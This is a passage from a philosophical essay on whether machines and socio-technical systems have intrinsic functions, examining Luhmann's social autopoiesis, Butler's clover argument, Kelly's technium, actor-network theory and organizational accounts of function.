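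A cell meets all six criteria, since its own chemistry makes the fatty molecules that line up to form its membrane. Social systems have the most trouble with the criteria about boundaries and production. A town has no membrane, and its inhabitants are produced by their parents, not by the town. Mingers concluded that social systems are hard to call autopoietic in the strict sense. He also doubted that Luhmann had solved the problem of production, because one communication may prompt another but a person still has to make it. In a 1999 paper, Mingers tried to use structuration theory to reconnect Luhmann's communications with individuals. The theory holds that people's actions reproduce the social structures that shape those actions.

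In *Autopoiesis vs. social autopoiesis*, Radosavljevic applied the same six criteria to firms and concluded the opposite, that firms are autopoietic in a "communicative space". The result evidently depends on what we count as components, since a firm fails the criteria if its components are employees but may meet them if its components are communications.

Luhmann denied that he had simply borrowed a biological idea. As Becerra and Giordano explain, he first generalized autopoiesis into a form of organization of which living cells are one example, and then worked out what it would mean for communication. He also replaced the boundary in space with one in time. A cell's components last long enough to form a wall, but communications do not, so what belongs to society depends on which events connect with earlier communications. Luhmann thought this made society more completely closed than any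 organism, since an organism has other organisms around it but there is no communication outside society.

This is a reasonable answer to the objection that a society has no physical boundary. The objection matters little for functions, since Montévil and Mossio's definition does not mention such a boundary. The difference between a society and an organism matters more when we ask what counts as failure. An animal dies if its heart stops pumping. But Luhmann (2006) says in *System as Difference* that the biological idea of death does not apply to societies, because very different societies can follow one another without a break. A social system would end if all communication stopped, but it is hard to say which lesser changes would end it. If the same is true of a waterworks, the standard for judging how well its pump works is less definite than the standard for a heart.

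### The exchange of 2015

The journal *Constructivist Foundations* devoted a set of papers to this dispute in 2015. In the main article, *The Autopoiesis of Social Systems and its Criticisms*, Hugo Cadenas and Marcelo Arnold reviewed the objections and concluded that sociologists were justified in using the concept.

King's commentary, *Does Social Systems Theory Need a General Theory of Autopoiesis?*, found it unclear which concept of autopoiesis Cadenas and Arnold wanted to extend, or why sociology needed it. *Missing*, another commentary, argued that the concept leaves out key aspects of human societies and that using it this way damages the concept itself. In contrast, Milan Zeleny argued in *Autopoiesis Applies to Social Systems Only* that every organism is a society of interacting components, so all autopoiesis is social. Maturana's commentary, *What Is Sociology?* (2015), proposed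 that sociologists should study how human beings arose from a social way of living. Cadenas and Arnold replied that his definition of social relations, which covers only relations of mutual care and honesty, would exclude much of what sociologists study.

Of these writers, Zeleny gives the most support for including pumps, because he wants to discuss physical components that do things rather than labels and descriptions. But treating organisms as societies does not show that a particular society makes or repairs its own parts. King's question about why we need the concept of autopoiesis is more useful here, because we can study whether payments lead to further payments, or whether a utility maintains its pumps, without deciding whether either is autopoietic.

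### Poli's comparison with Rosen

Poli sees Luhmann as the third in a line of sociologists who tried to explain how a society outlives its members. Vilfredo Pareto's explanation was that people have children. Talcott Parsons objected that this is biology and said that a society reproduces its roles. Luhmann added that roles survive only if people continue to give them a meaning, and that this meaning can change. For example, a waterworks may have had fitters for a century, but people probably expect very different things of a fitter today. Each explanation is less physical than the one before, though Poli points out that a social system can follow its own laws and still need a material basis.

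Poli prefers the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who began to develop his (M,R)-systems, short for metabolism and repair, about twenty years before anyone spoke of autopoiesis. Some components of such a system turn raw materials into products, while others replace those components when they wear out. The system must also produce the components that do the replacing. Poli considers this theory more general and more precise than autopoiesis. He credits Rosen with distinguishing two kinds of loop that Luhmann and others conflate. Horizontal loops connect things of the same kind, as in ordinary feedback. Hierarchical loops connect parts with the whole they belong to, so that a part behaves differently once removed from that whole.

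Rosen's scheme suits a waterworks much better than Luhmann's does, because it concerns what makes and repairs what, and does not require the components to be alike. A crew can repair a pump, and a college can train the crew. But the scheme also requires something in the system to replace the college's teachers, so we soon have to include schools and families.

### Machines that take part in communication

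Luhmann also had a theory of technology, in which closure means something different. Kallinikos (2005), in *The order of technology*, explains that engineers make a machine predictable in two steps. First they reduce a complicated situation to a few causes and effects, which Luhmann calls functional simplification. Then they put a "protective cocoon" around these causes and effects so that nothing else interferes, which is functional closure. A pump, for example, has a casing and a filter, and the utility also protects it by stocking spare parts and letting only trained staff touch it. Because people construct this closure around the machine from outside, it is no evidence that the machine maintains itself, and it fits Nicholson's view of machines rather well.

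Kallinikos argues that computer networks make this protection harder to maintain. When a company connects its stock control, purchasing and accounts, a fault in one can spread to the others, and the connections are often too complicated for anyone to predict how.

Some of Luhmann's successors have suggested that technology has become a closed system of its own. André Reichel argued in 2011 that technology is organized around the distinction between working and failing, as law is around legal and illegal. Watson and Romic applied this idea in 2024 to ChatGPT, which they described as an autopoietic subsystem of technology. Zönnchen and colleagues discuss several of these writers and object that none of them shows that technology is capable of re-entry, which means applying a system's basic distinction to the system itself. Scientists do this when they ask whether their own methods lead to true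 results.

The lack of re-entry would show only that technology does not deal in meanings as minds and societies do. It would not rule out autopoiesis, because a cell, the original example of autopoiesis, cannot reflect on its own distinctions either. Another of their remarks, that a data centre depends on people to build it and cannot reproduce its own components, is more relevant.

Zönnchen and colleagues also deny that language models are autopoietic, but they think these models have a new kind of relationship with society. A language model learns patterns from an enormous record of past communication, including patterns its developers do not know about, whereas a programmer specifies exactly what an ordinary program does. *Exploring Generative AI-User Interactions through Self-Programming and Structural Coupling* (Kim, 2025) applies Luhmann's idea of structural coupling to the relationship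 between such systems and their users.

Elena Esposito has developed the best-known Luhmannian account of communication between people and algorithms, which she calls "artificial communication". *Answer engines and other communication partners* (2026) contrasts language models with search engines. Someone who uses a search engine communicates *through* it with the people who wrote the pages it finds, whereas someone who asks a language model a question communicates *with* the model, because the answer may be one that nobody has written before. The model does not need to understand the question. The receiver completes a communication, so it is enough that a person takes the output as an answer and goes on from there. In Esposito's view, the model exploits the intelligence of the people who wrote its training data, and she does not treat it as another person.

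Fenoglio accepts this account but thinks that Luhmann and Esposito leave out responsibility. They explain how a machine's output enters communication, but not why some outputs count as correct or justified, or who has to answer for them. In 2024, for example, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Fenoglio argues that making a model more capable would not make it responsible, because responsibility depends on having a place in a practice in which people hold one another to account. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a place.

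Esposito and Fenoglio both assume that a person receives the output. *When Programmes Disagree About Programmes* (2026) asks whether two language models could communicate with each other. For the study, ChatGPT and Gemini were given "Unhandled Love", a poem that is also a very short computer program. The program creates an object called "love" that nothing in it can handle, so it crashes. Both models at first interpreted the poem in emotional terms. Each model was then shown the other's answers, and their interpretations diverged. Gemini presented the crash as a sacrifice for love, while ChatGPT treated it as the result of a missing instruction. Each model's replies then began to portray the other as a romantic or a cold logician.

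The authors present this as an illustration, not a test. They chose which answers to pass on, introduced some of Luhmann's concepts themselves and did not repeat the exchange. They also give little weight to both models' agreement with their interpretation, since language models tend to agree with their users. Drawing on the exchange, they propose that for programs to communicate, later outputs would have to respond selectively to earlier ones, and stable expectations would have to form that influence what comes next. They think this could happen between organizations, for instance when one bank's credit-scoring program affects how other companies' programs assess risk. They leave open whether such exchanges would belong to the organizations involved or form a system of their own.

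Even if programs can communicate in this way, only their communications would belong to society. The computers that run them would remain in society's environment with the pump and the fitter, as a person's brain does during a conversation.

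## Machines that reproduce through human beings

Unlike Luhmann, who placed machines outside society, the English writer Samuel Butler (1835–1902) put them at the centre and treated people as the means by which machines reproduce. On this view, a pump can reproduce even though it needs engineers and fitters to do so, just as a plant can reproduce even though it needs bees.

### Butler's letter and Butler's novel

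Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper, the Press, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius. It describes machines as a new kingdom of life that is developing much faster than plants and animals. Watches, for example, descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day replace clocks altogether. In the letter, usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, presumably because people keep making the machines that serve them well.

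Butler predicted that machines would become the superior race and keep people much as people keep horses and dogs. They would treat us kindly because they would need us to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. But he conceded that until machines developed reproductive organs, they would depend entirely on people for the survival of their species. He ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, we were already enslaved.

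Butler withdrew the concession in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country whose people have destroyed their machines. The narrator translates the treatise that persuaded them, *The Book of the Machines*, which argues that machines only appear to lack a reproductive system. It is unclear how seriously Butler meant this. He denied that he was laughing at Darwin, but he also called these chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". Later writers used the analogy in earnest, so it is worth examining regardless of his intent.

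### The clover argument

The argument comes in the treatise's second part, *The Machines*, as a reply to people who say that machines cannot become living things because they do not reproduce. Set out as steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Anything that systematically produces new machines is a reproductive system for machines.
2. Machines systematically produce other machines, with human help.
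3. Red clover reproduces only with the help of the humble bee (now usually called the bumblebee), yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system.
4. So the need for human help does not show that machines lack one.

Butler adds that the bee is part of the clover's reproductive system, and asks why people should not be part of the machines'.

He slightly exaggerates the clover's dependence on bumblebees, since honeybees pollinate some red clover too. But New Zealand had no bumblebees in his day, and its red clover had working flowers but set little seed until settlers brought bumblebees from England in 1885.

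Butler then considers the objection that machines do not produce their own kind. Thimbles, for example, are made by a machine, not by other thimbles. He replies that a butterfly does not directly produce a butterfly either, but lays an egg that becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis. This reply fails because the egg eventually becomes a butterfly that lays eggs, whereas a thimble never becomes the machine that stamped it.

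Butler's comparison with ants is better. Most ants never breed, but they find food for a colony that produces more ants, and perhaps most machines likewise do other work while a few do the breeding. He also says that a complicated machine such as a steam engine is more like a city than a single thing. Each part has its own "special breeders", and another department assembles the parts. His account therefore extends from the single machine to something like a whole industry, including its people. We reached the same point by tracing the waterworks' pump back to its suppliers.

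Butler describes how such an industry keeps its workers working. An engine driver obeys his employers because they provide food and warmth, just as the engine runs because someone supplies it with coal and water. Haff makes much the same point about the technosphere with his rules of performance and provision.

### The case for extra limbs

The narrator of *Erewhon* also summarizes a reply, in the last chapter on the machines. Its author holds that machines are limbs kept outside the body, and calls man "a machinate mammal". A spade's shaft acts as an extra bone and its blade as a new kind of hand. An umbrella is an organ for wet weather, and a pocketbook holds part of its owner's memory. A train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once, if they can pay the fare. Rich people therefore have more limbs than poor ones, and the author classifies people by their horsepower. In a later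 preface to *Erewhon*, Butler recalls that he developed a different view of machines in a second article for the Press and reused it in the novel.

The Erewhonians sided with the attack on machines. After years of argument about whether to spare a mangle used by washerwomen, they destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years, a period chosen to be just long enough to include the mangle.

The two authors agree about most of the facts. People make machines, and civilized people could not live as they do without them. They disagree about whether machines exist for the sake of people or people for the sake of machines, and neither gives a way to settle it. The theory of limbs also has the weakness we found in treating glasses and pacemakers as parts of the body, since a passenger who pays a fare doesn't maintain the train. *The Book of the Machines* overlooks a similar difference when it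 calls an eggshell, a nest and an egg-cup equally machines, although the hen makes the first two and a potter makes the third.

### McLuhan's bees and Dyson's numbers

The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan gave the clover argument its best-known form. In *Understanding Media* (1964) he wrote that man becomes "the sex organs of the machine world, as the bee of the plant world". Later in the book he says that this has always been so. The first remark comes from the chapter *The Gadget Lover*, which also describes technologies as extensions of the body, such as the wheel as an extension of the foot. McLuhan therefore combines the two positions that Butler gave to opposing sides. He does not argue for the comparison with bees, but he adds that people keep finding new ways to modify their technology and that the machine world provides them with wealth in return.

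George Dyson, a historian of technology, took Butler's title for a book about computing. In extracts published as *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), he answers the objection that programs do not reproduce because people write and copy them. Dyson distinguishes replication, which produces an exact copy, from reproduction, which produces something similar. Organisms reproduce, but genes replicate, inside a cell that supplies the materials and machinery. He argues that a program corresponds to a piece of DNA rather than to a whole organism, so its need for a host makes it more like something in the living world.

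Dyson's most interesting evidence comes from experiments that the mathematician Nils Barricelli began in 1953 on an early computer in Princeton. Barricelli set up a row of 512 places in the computer's memory, put in random numbers chosen by drawing playing cards, and gave the computer rules for moving and copying them. A number could be copied only when different numbers were present. Over thousands of generations, groups of numbers formed that were copied together, exchanged members and repaired themselves when Barricelli deleted some of their numbers at random. Parasitic numbers also spread, until he changed the rules to restrain them. He refused to say whether the groups were alive, because nobody had clearly defined "living".

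Dyson then suggests that ordinary software has spread in a similar way, with people as its symbiotic hosts. The philosopher Peter Suber, in his *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, finds symbiosis between people and machines more plausible than the usual stories about solitary robots, but complains that Dyson argues for it too briefly. Software also differs from Barricelli's numbers in how much human work goes into it. By Dyson's own account, programmers spent five thousand working years writing and correcting one operating system, IBM's OS/360.

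### What Kelly means by "wants"

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, applies the idea to technology as a whole, which he calls the technium. In a talk to launch his book *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) points out that a mobile phone requires perhaps a thousand other technologies to exist. He thinks technologies depend on one another so closely that they form a kind of superorganism that includes the people connected to it.

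When he says that this superorganism wants something, he means that it tends towards it, as a plant leans towards light. He doesn't think it is conscious, and he credits it with only slight autonomy, though he believes this is growing. An essay on his website The Technium, also called *What Technology Wants*, lists the tendencies, including greater diversity, specialization, complexity, energy efficiency and beauty.

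The essay proposes three kinds of evidence. The first is the order in which technologies developed in regions such as China, South America and Europe when they had little contact. If the order was the same in each, local culture probably did not determine it. The second is biological evolution, which Kelly regards as the technium's predecessor. In the talk he says that eyes evolved independently about thirty times and flapping wings four times, and he takes this as a sign that evolution has preferred directions. Many biologists would accept the examples but not the general direction. The third is the long-run record of technology itself. Early hammers, for instance, did every job, while later ones each suited a particular trade.

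Simultaneous invention is further evidence of the first kind. According to Boing Boing's 2010 review of the book, Kelly holds that several people arrive at nearly every great invention at nearly the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. This is good evidence that the telephone did not depend on Bell, but much weaker evidence that technology has an agenda, since both men were trying to improve the same telegraph system and hoped to sell to the same customers. Kelly himself attributes part of the bias in invention to physics and mathematics, which would limit any engineer's options whether or not technology had an agenda.

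For the comparison with a plant to hold, Kelly would also have to show that a tendency towards specialization or beauty helps to sustain the technium, as leaning towards light helps to keep a plant alive. A tendency alone is not enough, since water also tends to run downhill. A reviewer in American Scientist calls his list of tendencies arbitrary and doubts that they are compatible, since greater complexity, for example, may not bring greater efficiency.

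Kelly comes closer to showing this in another essay, *Humans Are the Sex Organs of Technology*. Technology makes people richer and gives them more leisure, so they buy and make more technology, some of which they need just to keep the rest going. This feedback loop does help to sustain technology, but Kelly admits that no technology yet reproduces or sustains itself without people. He argues that it can still have an agenda, just as human minds have their own aims while depending on animal bodies. He also compares technology to a two-year-old, who cannot survive without parents but already has demands.

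The comparison with a child is misleading in one respect. Parents supply the food, but the child's own body turns it into bone and muscle and heals cuts. A machine usually needs people to repair it as well as supply it, so a system that contains the machine is closed only if it also includes those people. Kelly sometimes counts people as parts of the technium, but the comparison of people to its parents then no longer applies.

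### Logan's obligate symbionts

In *The Teleodynamics of Culture, Language, Organization, Science, Economics and Technology*, the physicist Robert Logan (2015) describes all six as obligate symbionts of human beings, a term for organisms that cannot live without their partners. Logan starts from the linguist Morten Christiansen's suggestion that a language is like an organism that has evolved to be easy to learn, because children would not pass on a language they could not learn. Logan extends this to technology, where the tools that last are those that help a society survive, and to science, which discards theories that conflict with observation.

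Logan takes his general framework from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who calls systems "teleodynamic" if they create, maintain and reproduce themselves as distinct individuals. Logan thinks all six qualify, except that their human hosts must supply the energy.

Energy is not a serious exception, since every organism gets its energy from outside. Much technology doesn't even get its energy through its user's body. *The Book of the Machines* already noted that a spade works on the food its user eats, while a steam engine burns fuel in a "stomach" of its own.

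Maintenance is a much bigger difficulty. Aphids carry bacteria called *Buchnera* that cannot live anywhere else, yet each bacterium still builds most of its own proteins. In science, scientists do the maintenance by checking theories and discarding bad ones. If they are part of science, it may maintain itself, but then they are not its hosts. If they are only its hosts, the maintenance comes from outside. Logan calls technology both a symbiont, which requires people to be outside it, and self-maintaining, which requires them to be part of it.

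### How far the clover argument goes

Butler's comparison leaves out the fact that bees do not redesign clover. A bee carries pollen between flowers but does not choose the shape of the next plant's leaves, whereas an engineer who orders a new pump may change the impeller, the metal and the motor. The human contribution is therefore far greater than the bee's. This does not refute Butler, because people have redesigned clover too. In the twentieth century, plant breeders used the drug colchicine to double red clover's chromosomes and obtain larger plants, which still reproduce by seed. Something can therefore have a reproductive system even when outsiders interfere with it or change its design.

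The redesigned clover has a carrier of its inherited form, which a pump generally lacks. The pollen and the ovule contain the instructions for a new clover plant, and any suitable bee can bring the two together without knowing anything about clover. A pump's form is in drawings, moulds and the memories of skilled workers. If all of these disappeared, people who owned a working pump could still take it apart and copy it, as Soviet engineers did in the 1940s with American B-29 bombers that had landed in their country, but they would have to work out the instructions from the pump itself. Butler blurs this distinction when he says that sperm cells, like bees, are separate creatures that help with reproduction, because a sperm cell contains half of the instructions for the offspring and a bee only transports the clover's.

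Dyson's version of the argument passes this test, because a copy of a program contains the instructions for further copies. Butler's version may also pass if we apply it to a manufacturer with the drawings, tools and staff to keep making the same pump for decades. But the pump then resembles a leaf more than a whole clover plant, and we would still have to show that the manufacturer reproduces as a unit on which natural selection could act.

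Even perfect copying would not give a pump an intrinsic function on the organizational account, because a thing can be copied without helping to maintain what copies it. A chain letter, for example, does not help maintain the people who send it on. Barricelli's numbers are a more complicated example because they helped one another to be copied, somewhat like the two catalysts Bich imagines in the pores of a rock. But they did not help maintain the computer, which engineers had to keep running.

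Clover, by contrast, feeds its bees, and Butler and McLuhan both say that machines similarly provide for people. Butler's treatise predicts that humanity would die out within six weeks if it lost all its machines and all knowledge of how to make them. That is surely too pessimistic, given how long people lived with very few tools, but a modern city could not last long without pumps. This mutual dependence is the part of the view that matters to an organizational theorist, whether or not anyone calls it reproduction.

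Copying matters more on the selected-effects theory. If people kept building pumps of a certain type because earlier ones moved water, moving water may be the function of the later ones. Millikan extends her theory to tools in roughly this way. The pump in an ornamental fountain would then have the same function as an identical pump in a waterworks, whereas the organizational account treats the two differently.

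## Networks of people and things without closure

Haff, Luhmann and Butler disagree about what belongs to the system that keeps itself going, but they all assume that there is one. Actor-network theorists, whose approach Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed in the 1980s, do not assume this. In their view, people and things form associations that last only while someone or something maintains them, and we have no reason to expect a closed whole behind them. An actor-network theorist studying a waterworks would ask who and what keeps water in the mains, rather than whether the whole maintains itself.

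"Network" is a slightly unfortunate word for this. Latour (1999) complained that people now used it to mean instant access to unchanged information, whereas he and his colleagues had meant a series of transformations.

### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

Callon's *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986) follows three French researchers who tried to save a scallop fishery in Brittany. Overfishing, starfish and hard winters had almost destroyed the scallops at Brest, and catches in St Brieuc Bay were falling too. In Japan the researchers had seen growers hang collectors in the sea. Scallop larvae anchored to the collectors and grew out of reach of predators until the growers moved the young scallops to the sea bed. Nobody knew whether the French species would anchor the same way.

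Callon sets himself three rules. He takes no side in the arguments he studies, whether they concern scallops or society. He describes people and natural things in the same vocabulary, and he doesn't decide beforehand what is natural and what is social. Scallops, fishermen and scientists are therefore all actors in his account. Latour prefers the term "actant", borrowed from the study of narrative, for anything that acts, including a starfish or a tidal current.

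Callon uses "translation" to mean the process in which one actor defines what others are and want, and comes to speak for them. The researchers first defined everyone's problem so that their own project was the solution. The scallops were dying out, the fishermen were ruining their future income and other scientists knew little about the species, so all three supposedly needed to know how larvae anchor. The researchers then tried to keep each group in the role they had given it. They protected the larvae with fine-netted bags and showed the fishermen's representatives graphs of the declining stock. They also had to find out what suited the larvae, which anchored better where tidal currents were weak and developed more slowly on straw or broom.

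In November 1974 the researchers presented their results in Brest. About a hundred anchored larvae were enough to persuade their colleagues that the species anchors. Callon compares this to an election, since a few larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, much as a few delegates represented the fishermen.

In later years the collectors stayed empty. One Christmas Eve, fishermen dredged up the young scallops that the researchers had placed in a protected part of the bay. Colleagues and funders began to have doubts. Callon concludes that an actor's identity and wishes result from its associations and can change with them. For example, the fishermen had counted as people who wanted to restock the bay until they dredged up the protected scallops.

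If the project had worked, it might have become a loop like the one in the apple orchard, with scallops supporting the fishermen and the fishermen's restraint preserving the scallops. Callon shows how easily such a loop can fail to form, but his case gives no reason to think that such loops never form.

### A door-closer on strike

*Where are the missing masses?* (Latour, 1992) begins with a notice on a door in Paris one freezing February. It said that the "groom", an automatic door-closer, was on strike, and asked people for God's sake to keep the door closed.

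Latour asks us to imagine a wall without a door. Anyone who wanted to go in would have to knock a hole in it and then brick it up again. A hinged door reduces this work to a gentle push. Latour calls such a transfer of work to a person or a thing "delegation". But visitors forget to close doors. A porter could close the door for them but would need wages and supervision every day, while a strong spring might slam it in someone's face. A hydraulic closer is gentler, because it stores energy from each person who pushes the door and releases it slowly. Pushing the door still takes some strength, so Latour's grandmother and small nephews could not get in unaided. He calls what a device requires of its users its "prescription".

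Latour recommends finding out what a thing does by imagining what people or other things would have to do if it weren't there. He says this gives the size of its "role, or function". Suppose a pump supplies a town of 10,000 people with 140 litres of water per person per day. Without it, they would have to carry 70,000 twenty-litre buckets from the river daily, so this is the work they have delegated to the pump.

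By the same test, the heart has a role, but so do the river and the pump in an ornamental fountain. Like Cummins's causal-role theory, the test doesn't determine whether a function is intrinsic.

Latour does not need self-maintenance either, because he explains a thing's stability by the work that goes into it. The door closes reliably as long as someone oils the hinges and the closer's parts keep working. While everything works, people forget the parts. Latour calls this "black-boxing", treating a complicated arrangement as a single unit and attending only to what goes in and what comes out. A breakdown draws attention back to the parts. In this case, Latour reports in a note, the piston was fine but the spring had failed. He criticizes moralists who call machines autonomous and overlook "the throngs of humans necessary to keep a machine alive".

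Delegating work to a machine also creates work for other people. Ribes, Jackson and colleagues (2013), in *Artifacts that organize*, illustrate this with a speed bump, which slows traffic without a police officer but needs traffic planners, engineers and road crews. They found something similar in the Open Science Grid, a network through which scientists share computing power. Automatic access spared the scientists much negotiation, but breakdowns showed how much work other people had been doing to keep it running.

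### Three weeks without a nozzle

Colmellere (2015), in *Repair in Socio-technical Systems*, studied a workshop with 54 employees in a pharmaceutical plant. In April 2004 a complicated nozzle stopped holding its vacuum, and production stopped for three weeks while a team of managers and experts repeatedly misdiagnosed the fault. They finally asked the technician who knew the nozzle best, who traced the fault to a small modification a colleague had made, apparently to improve the nozzle's performance. The repair took a few hours.

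The managers blamed the colleague's lack of skill. They also used the breakdown to strengthen their authority over production teams they had long found unmanageable. They added a maintenance engineer to the workshop's management but did not add maintenance technicians, and both the conflicts and the equipment problems continued. Colmellere argues that the attempt to repair the organization got in the way of repairing the machine.

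In the imagined water utility, the repair crew maintains the pump. In Colmellere's workshop, production continued even though this maintenance link worked badly. Operators routinely put off basic repairs and disconnected faulty equipment from the computerized control system, and outside contractors did much of the maintenance. The workshop could still have looked well maintained on an organization chart.

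For *Stewards of the Organization*, Reiss-Sorokin (2023) observed the supervisors of repair teams at a large American university. A mechanic on a routine job noticed water under an electrical unit and sent a supervisor a photograph. Repairs there require a work order, and since nobody had complained, the supervisor had to create one before sending a plumber. About an hour later the plumber reported that the problem was solved and that the drainage there was always a little slow. Supervisors also decide whether a job counts as an urgent response, routine prevention or a longer correction, which determines who does it and when. People therefore have to decide what counts as a fault as well as fix it.

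### Where actor-networks and closed systems differ

Actor-network theorists and organizational theorists disagree most clearly about whether a network has an inside. Latour thinks people build insides with walls, plugs and labels. Anyone may add paper to a photocopier, but a notice might reserve the toner for a secretary, and only a technician may open the sealed panels. Fences and locked valve chambers similarly restrict access to a waterworks. These limits determine who may touch a thing, but not what it depends on. The door-closer at La Villette, for example, also depends on the maps and roads that bring people to the door.

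Montévil and Mossio include only three of the five constraints in their example in the closed system. An actor-network theorist could include all five, and largely chooses where to stop. The two methods are still compatible up to a point, because although Callon's rules don't allow him to assume a closed loop at the start, someone who traced associations as carefully as he does might find one.

On the organizational account, a closed system also has norms of its own, whereas the norms in Latour's examples come from particular people. Latour describes a Berlin lock that releases a tenant's key only after the tenant has relocked the door. The lock enforces a norm set by whoever wanted the building locked. Latour calls an intended course of action a "program" and whatever works against it an "antiprogram". One person's program is to keep a door closed, and a furniture remover's is to keep it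 open. Nothing in Latour's account makes either program the network's own norm.

This affects how we describe a broken machine. Latour prefers the notice saying that the door closer is on strike to a plain statement that it isn't working, because he wants to use the same terms for people and machines. When the spring fails, the work of closing the door goes back to the visitors, and the closer has failed only relative to somebody's program. The nozzle example partly supports Latour, since one technician saw the modification as an improvement and the managers saw it as a mistake. But the nozzle would not hold a vacuum whatever anyone called it. On the organizational account, this failure would be a malfunction by the system's own standard if the nozzle's work helped to maintain the workshop that maintained the nozzle. Otherwise, Latour's description would be enough.

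"Changing associations" is a particularly poor description of a starfish eating a scallop larva, because it leaves out that the larva was maintaining itself and is now dead. Callon avoids the issue by saying that it doesn't matter what explains the scallops' drive to survive, but the explanation matters a great deal for deciding whether a pump is like a heart.

### Can a sociologist speak for scallops?

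The best-known attack on treating people and things alike is *Epistemological chicken*, by the sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley (1992). They compare sociologists who adopt ever more radical positions to people who dare one another to run across a road in front of traffic. Collins and Yearley accuse Callon and Latour of bringing back naturalism, the view that nature settles scientific disputes, and technical determinism, the view that machines determine how people live.

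Collins's method explains the objection. Collins (2014), in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, gives the example of the Catholic belief that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ. A sociologist can use upbringing to explain why some people in Ireland believe this and others do not, without saying whether the bread really changes. Collins thinks sociologists should study science the same way, as though the natural world had no effect on what people come to believe about it, but he isn't claiming that it has none.

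Callon breaks this rule when he includes the scallops' behaviour in his explanation. He learned about the larvae from the researchers' reports and from interviews, so he has to rely on the scientists whose authority he set out to study. He writes in a note that only the actors' definitions of the scallops' conduct count. But then the scallops themselves add nothing to the explanation, and if the empty collectors do explain something, Callon has to accept a fact about nature.

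Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, reply that their critics recognize only two kinds of explanation, by nature or by society. They regard both nature and society as results of the process they study, so neither can explain it. This is a good reason not to start with a fixed picture of society, but it doesn't explain how Callon knows what the larvae did. He may not need much expertise to know that a net was empty, but he would need it to say why.

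Organizational theorists can accept biologists' and engineers' findings, so this objection doesn't trouble them. They have a different reason to distinguish people from things. A fitter who leaves the waterworks goes on living, while an abandoned pump rusts. If we describe both only as actants, we lose the difference that Nicholson's argument depends on.

### Describing and explaining

Critics also complain that actor-network theorists describe events without explaining them. Reviewing one of Latour's books in 1990, the sociologist Olga Amsterdamska objected that he left social science with little to do but tell stories. If every arrangement lasts because its associations hold and collapses because they fail, we learn nothing about why one lasts longer than another. Callon explains the Christmas Eve raid by saying that the fishermen could not resist the catch and preferred immediate gain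 to a doubtful reward. This is plausible, but it is ordinary psychology and doesn't depend on the idea of translation.

Latour answers that critics expect the wrong kind of explanation. In the introduction to a later book on the theory, he proposes to examine what sociologists have "assembled" under the name of society, which they usually take for granted as a cause. He argues in *When things strike back* that the study of science and technology requires a new account of social explanation. He thinks a description that traces enough of the connections leaves nothing further to explain. This works well for a single event. Once we know that the spring failed and that visitors don't close doors, we know why the room was cold.

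An account without closure works less well for a waterworks that has kept its pumps running for a century while replacing all its staff and most of its pipes. Closure would help explain how it has lasted, because each repair would help bring in the money for the next. Finding out whether this happens would require the kind of tracing Latour recommends.

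## Where the system ends and whose ends it serves

An actor-network theorist chooses where to stop tracing connections. If a defender of closure must also choose where a system ends, the pump in a waterworks has no intrinsic function, because an intrinsic function can't depend on an observer. Montévil and Mossio deny that there is a choice, since they think closure itself determines the boundary between one living system and the next. *Ecosystem health and malfunctions* likewise places functions in the system, not in an outsider's changing viewpoint. Systems engineers are often more willing to accept a chosen boundary. In *A Systems-Theoretical Formalization of Closed Systems*, Shadab, Cody and colleagues (2023) offer a mathematical way to evaluate how people form a system's boundary, a process they call subjective.

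### Garson and the panic system

The liberality objection goes back to a 1976 example by the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a laboratory hose leaks a noxious chemical and knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but nobody would call knocking people out its function. Boorse was criticizing an earlier theory, but Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, argues that the organizational account has the same problem.

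Requiring organizational differentiation excludes the hose, because a leak does only one thing. Garson therefore offers panic disorder as a self-maintaining system with several distinct parts that still seem to have no functions. For example, someone feels lightheaded in a yoga posture, mistakes this for the start of a heart attack and panics. Afterwards they watch anxiously for odd sensations, which makes another panic attack more likely. They also avoid the posture, so they never learn that it is harmless. The vigilance, the false beliefs and the attacks help maintain the disorder in different ways, and the disorder maintains them. Yet psychologists describe panic disorder as a dysfunction.

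Defenders could reply that only parts that help to maintain an organism have functions. Garson points out that they gave up this reply when they found functions in ecosystems. The reply would also mean that the pump has no function, since a waterworks isn't an organism.

A more promising argument is that the panic system doesn't maintain what it is made of. Vigilance requires a brain, and the brain depends on a heart and lungs that don't depend on panic. In 2010 Mossio and Moreno gave the example of billiard balls that keep colliding on a frictionless table. The motion sustains itself, but no collision makes or repairs a ball. Similarly, in a bank run, withdrawals cause alarm and alarm causes withdrawals, but neither maintains the bank or its customers. In a waterworks, by contrast, people repair the pump with money that the pump helped bring in.

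Montévil and Mossio also hold that a group of constraints inside a larger closed system isn't closed in its own right. This excludes the panic system, but it also awkwardly implies that if a fitter belongs to a closed waterworks, the fitter's body is no longer a closed system. Montévil and Mossio soften this by allowing smaller systems a "tendency to closure", which can come in degrees. Bich's view that the partners in a symbiosis each remain closed seems more sensible, since a fitter's body goes on maintaining itself whether or not the fitter has a job.

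Garson accepts that functions can harm us. He thinks the parts of a tumour have functions, because cancer cells compete, multiply and evolve resistance to treatment. But he objects that persistence alone is the wrong kind of evidence for a function.

### Another look at the candle

Cusimano and Sterner argued in 2020 that the number of constraints in a system, and the relations between them, depend on how an investigator describes the system. They say that even a candle flame can realize closure when it is analyzed more thoroughly.

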